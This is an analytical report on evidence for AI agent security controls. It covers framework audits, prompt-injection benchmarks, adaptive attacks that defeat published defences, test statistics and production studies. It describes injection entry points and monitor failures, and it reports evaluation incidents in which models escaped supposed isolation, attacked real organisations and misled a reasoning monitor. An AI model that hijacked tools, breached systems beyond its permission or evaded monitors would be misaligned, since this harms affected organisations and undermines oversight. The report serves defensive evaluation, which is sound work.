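The presumption is also not evidence that the software is safer. EN 18286 began to carry it on 14 October, so a company that had followed the standard since July gained a legal advantage that day without changing anything.

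### Scoring frameworks against a list of threats

Researchers can compare frameworks against one list of threats instead of against each other. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), submitted to NIST in March, scored 16 frameworks on 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. It used a three-point scale for each threat and set 2 as the lowest acceptable average. The guidance from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative ranked first, with 65.3% coverage.

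It is unclear what 65.3% measures. The abstract also reports that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threat. If "coverage" means the same thing in both statements, they cannot both be true, because a framework's overall share cannot be higher than its share of its best category. The figure may be a percentage of the maximum score. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average of 1.96 would be 65.3% of the maximum, just below the acceptable average of 2. But then a framework that addressed none of the threats would still score 33%.

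The study's description of its method does not identify who assigned the scores or report whether a second scorer agreed. For the list of threats, a generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidates from a long technical description of agent systems, and one professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed them. The researchers told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models, including in NIST's publications. That makes sense for a study of multi-agent systems, but a framework gets no credit for covering more familiar dangers well, so a low score may reflect a difference in scope.

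The list could be more useful to the shop than the ranking. One entry describes approval systems that let an action go ahead if nobody responds in time, which an attacker can exploit by submitting a request on a Friday evening. The shop could check today whether its own system eventually pays refunds that nobody has approved.

An older audit, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), documented its coding better. Five researchers read NIST's AI RMF, a British data-protection toolkit and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI line by line. They recorded 136 passages that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written, and four industry experts reviewed the findings. Agreement among the researchers was between 0.84 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, so a reader can trust that they applied similar standards. But the audit's risk figures come from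 the researchers' judgements of likelihood and severity, and the paper acknowledges that two of the three documents were never meant as security guides. The researchers did the work between May 2023 and May 2024, so it does not show how well current guidance deals with agents.

### AAGATE, a design built from recognised frameworks

Some designers go further and build a system from other publishers' frameworks. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that supervises agents while they run, organised around the four functions of NIST's AI RMF. It maps risks with the MAESTRO threat-modelling framework, measures them with two existing scoring methods, and bases risk management on the Cloud Security Alliance's guide to testing agents by attacking them.

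The design is sensible in principle. Every outside action passes through a single gateway that checks it against policy and logs it. A second agent, running a different model, reviews the plans of high-risk agents before they act. If the reviewer raises a critical alert, another component cuts off the reviewed agent's network access. In the shop, the gateway would sit between the refund agent and the payment tool, and the reviewer might notice that a complaint about a kettle had led the refund agent to plan a payment to an unfamiliar card.

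Huang and colleagues report no experiment showing that it would. The paper contains no attack test, no detection rate for the reviewing agent and no timing for what they call a "millisecond kill-switch". It includes screenshots of a prototype and a link to the code, which support the claim that someone can build such a system and are useful to engineers. Huang and colleagues fairly describe their choice of frameworks as a "defensible hypothesis", but they also conclude that AAGATE is a "robust, end-to-end solution" without reporting a test of its robustness. Even if each borrowed framework had strong evidence, the combination would need its own tests, since the same malicious email might also mislead the reviewing agent.

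AAGATE's crosswalk links its features to the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The column headed "Evidence in AAGATE" mostly refers to sections of the paper that describe the features. The table also cites clauses 8.5, 8.6 and 8.7 of ISO/IEC 42001, but clause 8 ends at 8.4. The kind of automated consistency check Voicu recommends would have caught this error.

### Agreement among frameworks that borrow from each other

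If five frameworks all recommend human approval for large payments, the strength of that evidence depends on whether their publishers reached the recommendation independently. Suppose a publisher has an 80% chance of recommending approval if it works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. One recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it turns even odds that approval works into odds of 2 to 1 in favour. Five independent recommendations would double the odds five times, to 32 to 1. If four of the publishers copied the first, the odds would remain 2 to 1.

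Real frameworks fall between these extremes, because their writers share sources and often belong to the same groups. AAGATE's lead author also co-wrote OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, and two other contributors work with OWASP. The AAGATE paper describes MAESTRO as the Cloud Security Alliance's framework but cites an OWASP guide for it, so a reader could easily mistake one set of ideas for two separate endorsements. AAGATE's checklist for the OWASP Top 10 runs to number 13, and the last three entries come from frameworks that several of AAGATE's authors wrote.

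Frameworks often do well to borrow, and one that ignored earlier work would probably be worse. Experts who copy a recommendation may also have checked it first, which would make their agreement some evidence for it. But a buyer needs to trace each recommendation to its source to count the separate pieces of evidence. For the refund rule, the source may be MITRE's ATLAS, which recommends human approval but lists no references for it. A second framework that cites ATLAS adds another publisher's name and perhaps another expert's judgement, whereas one that reports its own trial of approval, even on a few hundred refunds, would add evidence of whether approval works.

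## What can attack tests before release show?

Attacking an AI system before release is the most direct way to find out whether a control works. Researchers collect attacks into benchmarks, standard tests that others can rerun. The results provide evidence about effectiveness, which incident mappings and crosswalks rarely do. But the results apply only to the system and attacks tested.

### How a security benchmark works

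Many studies of prompt injection use the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings for an agent: an office suite, a team chat, a travel agency and an online bank. Each setting has tools the agent can call and a record of its current state, such as account balances. Each test case pairs a legitimate user task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker goal, such as making the agent send money to a stranger. The test injects text meant to achieve the attacker's goal into material the agent will read while working on the user's task.

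The bank setting has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which make 144 cases. The four settings together have 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which make 629 cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, a short program checks the state of the simulated setting. If money has reached the stranger's account, the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues did not have another language model judge the outcome, because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

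The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little unless we also know how many user tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. An agent that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless to the online shop. A low rate can also mean that the model is not capable enough to do what the attacker wants. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

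### Testing a model, a control or a whole system

The shop could test its model by giving it an email with hidden instructions and seeing whether it calls the payment tool. It could test one control, such as a filter that looks for injected instructions, by running a few hundred emails through it and counting how many it catches. Or it could test the whole system by sending an email to a full copy of its support system and checking whether a refund goes out. That test would include the $200 approval rule, the employee who applies it and any limits set by the payment provider.

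A shop can be fairly safe even if its model fails an attack test, for example because the payment provider only refunds the original card. A system can also fail even though each part passes its own test, for example if a careful approver has to rely on a hijacked agent's summary.

Results for a single model depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which contains the model's test results. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so a buyer who saw only that result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model use a screen.

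Attack success also depends on where the malicious text enters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models with identical text in two places, the data a tool returned and the description of what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the data and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two rankings, close to the 39 expected if the rankings were unrelated. For most models, though, testing only the data understated their vulnerability only slightly. The median model's attack success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher at its weaker entry point than in the data test.

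### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testers write a fixed attack in advance and use it unchanged against every system. They revise an adaptive attack to suit each defence. Criminals can revise their attacks too, so a defence that stops only fixed attacks may not last long.

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early comparison of existing attacks with new ones developed for a specific model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on other tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

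*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences targeted prompt injection and others targeted jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in outside data, rose from 2% to 96%. A filter called PIGuard did better but still let 71% of attacks through. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

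Nasr and colleagues allowed their attacks a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether they could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. Their figures therefore can't be used to predict how often a casual fraudster would get through. They also tested different defences in different ways, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

Researchers have since built defences with adaptive attackers in mind. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared existing defences on 420 fixed cases and 40 adaptive ones, using two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the most successful attack against each defence, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of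 this increase may come from the choice of cases, because the 40 adaptive cases were ones where the undefended model was already vulnerable.

He and colleagues also tested their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check that each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against it on average 2.92% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B. The most effective attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 57.5% of cases without a defence and 7.5% with RETA. That is a large improvement, but the 7.5% is based on three successes in 40 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 20%. Under adaptive attack, the agent also completed fewer user tasks with RETA (55.8%) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%).

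Adaptive attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time on average here, on Qwen3-4B, compared with 96% in the 2025 re-test by Nasr and colleagues. The two tests used different models, cases and attacks, so the papers don't show which difference caused the gap. RETA's low figures call for the same caution until outsiders attack it.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues made 360 web pages with deceptive pop-ups to test agents that use websites. Half the pages were for agents that see only screenshots, and half were for agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and links. They tested 10 defence set-ups for the first group and 11 for the second, with 540 runs for each. On average, adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time against the first group and 91.99% against the second.

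Adaptation explains only part of those results. On the unchanged pages, the published attack success rates average about 78% for the screenshot agents and 81% for the others, so most of the defences had failed before any adaptation. Four of the defences had stopped every attack in an older benchmark, as these attack success rates for the agents with page access show.

| Defence | Older benchmark | New pages, unchanged | New pages, adapted to the defence |
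|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | Not tested |
| WARD-0.8B (detector) | 0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD-2B (larger version) | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

The two WARD detectors failed as soon as the pop-ups stopped stating their malicious purpose. SnapGuard was the only detector that an attacker had to understand in order to defeat. A new set of fixed attacks can therefore expose a weak defence nearly as well as adaptive attacks can, at least until developers train on the fixed set.

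Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their pages, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. The pages were not changed after the retraining, so the 0% doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapted to it. The main tests also used a single small model, although the successful pages worked on two other models more than 80% of the time.

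Other 2026 studies found much the same. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports tests of ten defences on five models. Fixed benchmarks often made the defences look better than they were, and many defences were either insecure or made the agent less useful. Vaguely specified user tasks were especially vulnerable, so a shop that tells its agent to "deal with this complaint" may be at greater risk. *MetaPI* (November 2026) found no existing defence that kept both strong security and strong usefulness under adaptive attack. The pattern also holds for jailbreaks of much stronger models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all the fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

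An adaptive test can still be weak. In the *MetaPI* tests, a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time, because its safety training made it refuse to write attacks. Someone who tested with only that attacker would have mistaken its refusals for the strength of the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, handles a similar problem well. The researchers tried an adaptive attack tool, but in most set-ups it never found a first success to learn from. They left those runs out of their evidence, since "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claimed robustness only against fixed attacks.

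### What a large benchmark can leave out

A benchmark can have many cases and still cover few situations. The InjecAgent benchmark has 1,054 cases because its designers combined 17 user tools with 62 attacker cases. In an audit, Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with the twelve types of setting in which their incident registry records agent failures. InjecAgent covered three of them: workplace assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). It had no cases for the other nine, which include add-ons, agent memory stores and multi-agent systems.

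Even three places is a generous count, because InjecAgent runs every case in one generic test program, and Kumar and colleagues assigned cases to places by asking what product each tool resembled. A critic could reasonably group the cases differently, but InjecAgent would still leave out failures that involve no attacker.

InjecAgent is meant to test prompt injection, so its narrow scope isn't a flaw. But "passed 1,054 security tests" is evidence about prompt injection, not about agent failures in general. Another thousand cases of the same type would make the estimate for prompt injection more precise, but they wouldn't test for other kinds of failure.

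### What zero successes can show

Suppose the shop runs 629 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^629. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^629 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.0048

The shop could then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5%, but only for attacks like those it sampled. When every attack fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close approximation of this upper limit. For the 200 failed attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding environment, the limit is about 1.5%.

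However, AgentDojo's 629 cases are not independent, because they reuse the same 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. If cases with the same goal always turned out the same way, the shop would in effect have 27 trials, and the upper bound would be about 10.5%. The true bound probably lies between that and the bound for 629 independent cases. If the testers also used a single wording for every attack, as Debenedetti and colleagues did in their first comparison of models, they learned very little about any other wording.

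A success rate of 0.5% can still mean frequent losses. If 200 independent attempts each have a 0.5% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.63

A shop that received 200 such emails a month would have about a 63% chance of at least one success each month.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at the same rate of 0.5% over 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants still broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For the shop, whether handling refunds resembles one of those 13 scenarios matters more than the 0.5% average.

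These rates don't carry over directly to real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages most criminals wouldn't have. But in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it, so the rates leave out harmful actions that a user might have noticed.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumptions behind both calculations because they look for attacks the tester missed, rather than drawing at random from the tester's sample. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that every attack works once in 200 tries, or that one attack in 200 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who found that attack would then succeed every time.

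Attackers also learn from failures and share what works. In the competition, one family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One successful attack can therefore lead to losses at many shops at once, which a calculation that assumes independent attempts does not account for.

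Repeating an attack without learning from failures can succeed less often than independent odds would predict. CAISI repeated attacks on five attacker goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average reached only 80% because some goals remained hard however often the testers tried. The 63% figure is therefore only a rough guide. It may be too high for an attacker who keeps sending the same email, and far too low for one who improves it.

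### Why fixed tests are still useful

Fixed tests are cheaper than adaptive attacks and easy to repeat. Running adaptive attacks on all 420 cases would have cost too much, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40. The shop can rerun the same 300 malicious emails every time it changes its model or its instructions. If none succeeded last month and 12 succeed today, the update has probably broken something, and the shop can find out before customers or criminals do. The comparison is useful even if the 300 emails are a poor sample of what criminals will send next.

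A fixed set of attacks also allows a fair comparison of models at a given moment, because each model faces the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and reran them on newer models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which is good evidence of progress against those attacks. Anthropic compared its own models on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, and reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far. Such comparisons become less reliable once developers can train on the test. Dziemian and colleagues published only a small part of their attacks, which should slow that loss of reliability.

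Failing a fixed test is also more conclusive than passing one. If a filter misses attacks that have been public for two years, the shop can reject it without paying for a more elaborate test. If the filter catches them all, a harder test is worthwhile. Many criminals reuse old attacks, so a filter that stops only those still has some value.

### What a test report needs to state

To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know:

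- Which model version, settings, tools and controls the testers used. A result for the model alone doesn't cover the shop's whole system, and an update can make any result out of date.
- Where the malicious text entered, such as an email, a web page or a tool's description.
- Who the attackers were, what they knew about the defence, whether they could revise their attacks, and how many tries they had. Their success rate against the undefended system shows whether they were any good.
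- What counted as success, and whether a program, a language model or a person decided. Zhang and colleagues counted typing anything into a fake sign-in page, which is less than handing over a working password.
- The counts behind each percentage, including how many different tasks, goals and attack wordings the testers used and how often they repeated each one.
- Separate results for each attacker goal and for different numbers of attempts. CAISI's 57% was an average over goals as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program.
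- How many legitimate tasks the system completed with and without the defence, and how many false alarms it raised.
- Which entry points and types of failure the testers left out, including failures that need no attacker.
- Who ran the test, and whether they developed or sell the defence.

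## What would count as end-to-end validation in production?

End-to-end validation in production means measuring whether the whole deployed system, with its controls on, achieves the claimed result in real use. It is the most direct evidence for an effectiveness claim. Even a thorough attack test takes place in conditions that the testers chose, so the online shop also needs to know what happens after launch, when strangers write to the agent and busy staff approve its refunds.

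### What a production study needs

The study has to cover the system that customers use. For the shop, that means the current model and instructions, the agent's real permissions, and the real flow of emails, orders and payments. The approval rule has to be on, with the usual $200 limit and staff. If the shop puts two extra people on the queue during the study, the results will apply to a shop with more staff than it normally has.

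The shop should also write down beforehand what it will count as harm, such as money paid on refund requests found to be fraudulent within 90 days. Otherwise it could try ten measures and report only the one that improved. It has to count its failures, including the weekend when a manager switched the rule off to clear a backlog. Leaving out that weekend would show how well the rule works when people follow it, but not how much the shop gains by adopting it. The shop also needs a fair estimate of what it would have lost without the rule.

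Pilots rarely meet these requirements. They tend to involve volunteers and close supervision, and criminals may not have noticed the new system yet. Customer numbers show only that people want a product. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* collects customers' accounts of auto mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. One user at Gusto still checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. These accounts describe how people use a control, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

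A year without reported incidents is weak evidence too. Suppose 2% of organisations suffer a serious incident each year. An organisation with a useless control then has a 98% chance of avoiding one that year, and there is a 13% chance that 100 such organisations all avoid one (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). Some victims also never notice an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic told two organisations that its models had broken into their systems, and neither had detected the break-in.

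### How isolation failed in 2026

Those break-ins happened during tests that Anthropic uses to measure its models' hacking ability. A model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew the machines were online. Some models searched for their targets on the internet and attacked real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the main public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it.

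The prompt described the environment as isolated, but it wasn't. Anthropic had also switched off the models' usual safeguards against misuse, which is reasonable in a sealed environment, so neither isolation nor safeguards were in place. Nobody could have found the fault by testing the model or reading the prompt, but trying to open an outside web page from inside the assembled system would have revealed it in seconds.

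Anthropic's first count of the incidents was also too low. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents. In September it reported a fourth, which dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others of similar or worse severity.

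Checking isolation once, before a test starts, might not be enough. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares these cases with one at OpenAI, where agents escaped an environment meant to contain them by exploiting flaws in a shared software service. Raftari concludes that testers have to verify the boundary while the agent is running. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected its agents scanning for ways into other systems, but nobody stopped the evaluation. Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

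Anthropic later ran its monitors on records of its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. This test gives better evidence than incident mapping, since Anthropic ran the actual controls on the incident records. It still can't show what a model would have tried after a live monitor blocked its action.

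### Study designs

The easiest way to study a new control is to let it make decisions without enforcing them. The shop could keep its $200 rule and log which smaller refunds a new fraud detector would have held. After a month, the shop would know how many honest customers the detector would have delayed and how much known fraud it would have flagged. The shop wouldn't know whether staff would have rejected the flagged refunds, or how criminals would have reacted to the rejections.

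Staged release limits the damage a bad control can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature as a research preview on one subscription plan, with other customers to follow. Later customers can serve as a comparison group for earlier ones only if the two groups are alike, and people who sign up for previews are often unusually skilled or tolerant of risk.

In an authorised live attack exercise, testers attack the real system with the owner's permission. The shop's testers could mix 40 fake refund requests into two months of ordinary email and arrange to return any money they got. The approvers wouldn't know which requests were fake. If they approved 6 of the 40, the estimated failure rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 29%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*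 (2026) that approval steps may create an illusion of oversight if users passively click through them. A live exercise can measure how often that happens, but not how often criminals will attack.

Engineers can also make a control fail on purpose. The shop could take the approval queue offline for ten minutes and see whether large refunds wait or go out without approval. Or it could switch off its email filter only for the testers' messages and see whether the approval rule and the payment provider's limits still stop the payments. These trials show whether the remaining controls work and whether anyone notices the failure, but only for the failures that someone thought to cause.

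Before-and-after comparisons are easy to run but can mislead. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed a year of training in which employees received simulated phishing emails and immediate feedback. The share who fell for them was 8.5% in January, 2.8% in August and 4.2% on average in the last quarter. The fall from January is therefore 67% if measured to August, but 51% if measured to the last quarter. The rate was low during the summer holidays, and new employees accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks despite making up less than a tenth of the workforce during onboarding periods. A change in who was at work could therefore look like an effect of training. The study used randomised groups and monthly modelling to reduce these problems, but some confounding remained, according to the paper.

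Organisations also tend to buy protection after a bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they buy. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) addresses a different problem by recording when each control changed, so that it can link changes in incidents to documented changes in security. Incidents fell by only 4% to 9% in four financial organisations, probably because they already had strong controls, as the paper suggests. A framework's measured effect therefore depends partly on how weak its adopters' controls were at the start.

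A matched comparison pairs each shop that has the rule with a similar one that doesn't. Researchers can match on sales, payment provider and past fraud, but probably not on how careful the managers are, because nobody records that.

Randomised rollout deals with this problem by using a lottery to choose which shops get the control this year and which get it next year, so both groups should have similar proportions of careful managers. Experiments with comparison groups are feasible in security. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists several on phishing, including one from 2017 in which mindfulness training made participants less susceptible than rule-based training or no training did.

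Even a randomised trial can mislead if attackers move between the groups. Suppose 2% of shops in each of two equal groups would normally suffer an incident. If the security control only drives criminals from protected shops to unprotected ones, the rates might become 1% and 3%. The protected shops would have two-thirds fewer incidents than the others, although the total had not changed. To avoid this, researchers could randomise whole regions or markets and check whether incidents rise among the unprotected shops.

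### What to measure

| Measure | A definition the shop could use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Money lost to improper refunds, plus the number of customers whose data leaked | Losses that nobody discovers count as zero. |
| Detection time | Hours from the first improper refund until someone notices | The average leaves out attacks that nobody ever notices. |
| Containment | Money lost between detection and the last improper refund | A slow attacker makes the shop's response look good. |
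| Recovery | Hours until refunds work normally again and affected customers have their money | Restarting early looks fast even if the flaw remains. |
| Legitimate actions blocked | Honest refunds refused, or delayed by more than two days, per 1,000 | Customers who give up may not complain. |

A study that reports only one of these could make a worse framework look better. For example, better monitoring can double the number of recorded incidents while halving the money lost.

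### How many organisations a study needs

Serious incidents are rare, so studies that count them have to be large. Suppose a framework's publisher believes that adopting it cuts the share of organisations with a serious incident from 2% a year to 1%. A trial needs enough organisations to have a good chance of detecting that difference (its power, conventionally 80%) while keeping the risk of a false positive low (its significance level, conventionally 5%). The number needed in each group is roughly:

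n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The trial would follow about 4,600 organisations for a year, with 46 incidents expected in one group and 23 in the other. If each group had 200 organisations, the expected counts would be four and two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

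The number of organisations needed could be much higher. One cyber insurer recorded claims from 0.12% of its customers, and detecting a halving of a yearly rate that low would take about 39,000 organisations per group. Shared suppliers raise the number further, because one flaw at a payment provider could affect twenty shops at once, and those twenty would give researchers little more information than one.

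Researchers need fewer organisations if they measure a more common event. The shop could randomly assign refund requests to a $100 or a $200 approval limit. If 1% of refunds were improper under one limit and 0.5% under the other, about 4,700 requests per group would be enough to detect the difference, and a busy shop might handle that many within weeks. The result would measure actual harm, though only for one rule in one shop.

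### Field evidence from ordinary cybersecurity

Ordinary cybersecurity has had longer to collect field evidence, and the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Since 2014 the scheme has certified organisations that have five basic technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies a certificate. An earlier NCSC figure, based on 2022 claims, was 80%. In a speech published by the UK government, a minister cited the 92% and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working". NCSC has put the same figure under the heading "More resilient".

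These are claims that organisations actually made, so they are better evidence than any crosswalk. But better-run firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose there are 10,000 careful firms, of which 0.5% make a claim each year, and 10,000 careless ones, of which 2% do. If 80% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones get certified, and the certificate has no effect, the claims would be as follows.

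| Group | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 8,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 0.67% |
| Not certified | 2,000 | 9,000 | 190 | 1.73% |

Certified firms would make 61% fewer claims even though the certificate did nothing.

Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) offers some evidence of this kind of selection. Certified firms thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. Pye Tait noted that these firms "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure", though they may also have been overconfident. The evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It didn't try to measure the effect on attacks, because attacks are infrequent and firms may not report them. Among the holders, 82% were confident that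 the controls protect against common threats. But organisations that had never been certified reported similar confidence in their own security, so confidence is a poor measure of protection.

Selection alone probably can't explain a difference of 92%. If certification had no effect, careful firms would have to claim at no more than 8% of the careless firms' rate, which would be an extreme gap. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, the control most strongly linked to fewer claims was system hardening (removing unneeded features and closing off ways in), and firms that used it were 5.58 times less likely to claim. So certification probably does some good, but how much is unclear. Firms that received their insurance free may be more likely to forget they have it, which would reduce claims without reducing attacks. Anne W's article doesn't give the number of claims or the size of either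 group.

A fairer comparison might use firms that certified because they had to. In the Pye Tait survey, 35% gave a government contract requirement as their main reason for certifying. Researchers could compare those firms with similar ones whose contracts fell just outside the requirement.

The evaluation also cites a laboratory-style finding that the controls mitigate 99% of internet-based vulnerabilities. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) explains why a similar figure from the same line of research, 98.5%, probably overstates real protection. Researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random, found that 137 could affect four hypothetical firms, and assumed that the firms installed updates on time. Many real firms don't. Attackers also choose their targets, and they only ever exploit about 5% of vulnerabilities.

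Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. Reducing the number of ways into a system and installing security updates quickly were consistently the controls most strongly linked to better outcomes. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It cut the risk of compromise for individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but of the eleven controls in the Marsh study, it had the weakest link to fewer claims. Patchy implementation could explain the difference, or Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether the firm has it. If that also holds for AI agents, answering "yes" to "human approval" on a questionnaire will predict very little.

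None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and one finding in the review suggests selection bias. Among firms hit by ransomware, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't obviously help a firm restore its files, so firms that use it are probably better prepared in other ways too. Selection bias can also make security look less effective than it is. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because they are attractive targets.

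Insurers' results have the same ambiguity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the best-performing 25% of cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims paid as a share of premiums) averaging 29% below the market over eight years. The paper credits both careful customer selection and the controls insurers require, but the figures don't separate their effects.

### The nearest evidence for AI

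No published study appears to have measured whether organisations that adopt an AI security framework suffer less harm in production than similar organisations that don't. A March 2026 NIST review of how organisations monitor deployed AI found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

The closest study covers a single control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes several months of testing whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts. Anthropic ran attack tests, conducted a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, and analysed real production sessions. Auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. This comparison with human approval is valuable and rare, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and paid testers may be more or less careful than people doing their own work.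 The result also concerns a coding tool, so it is weak evidence about the shop's approvers.

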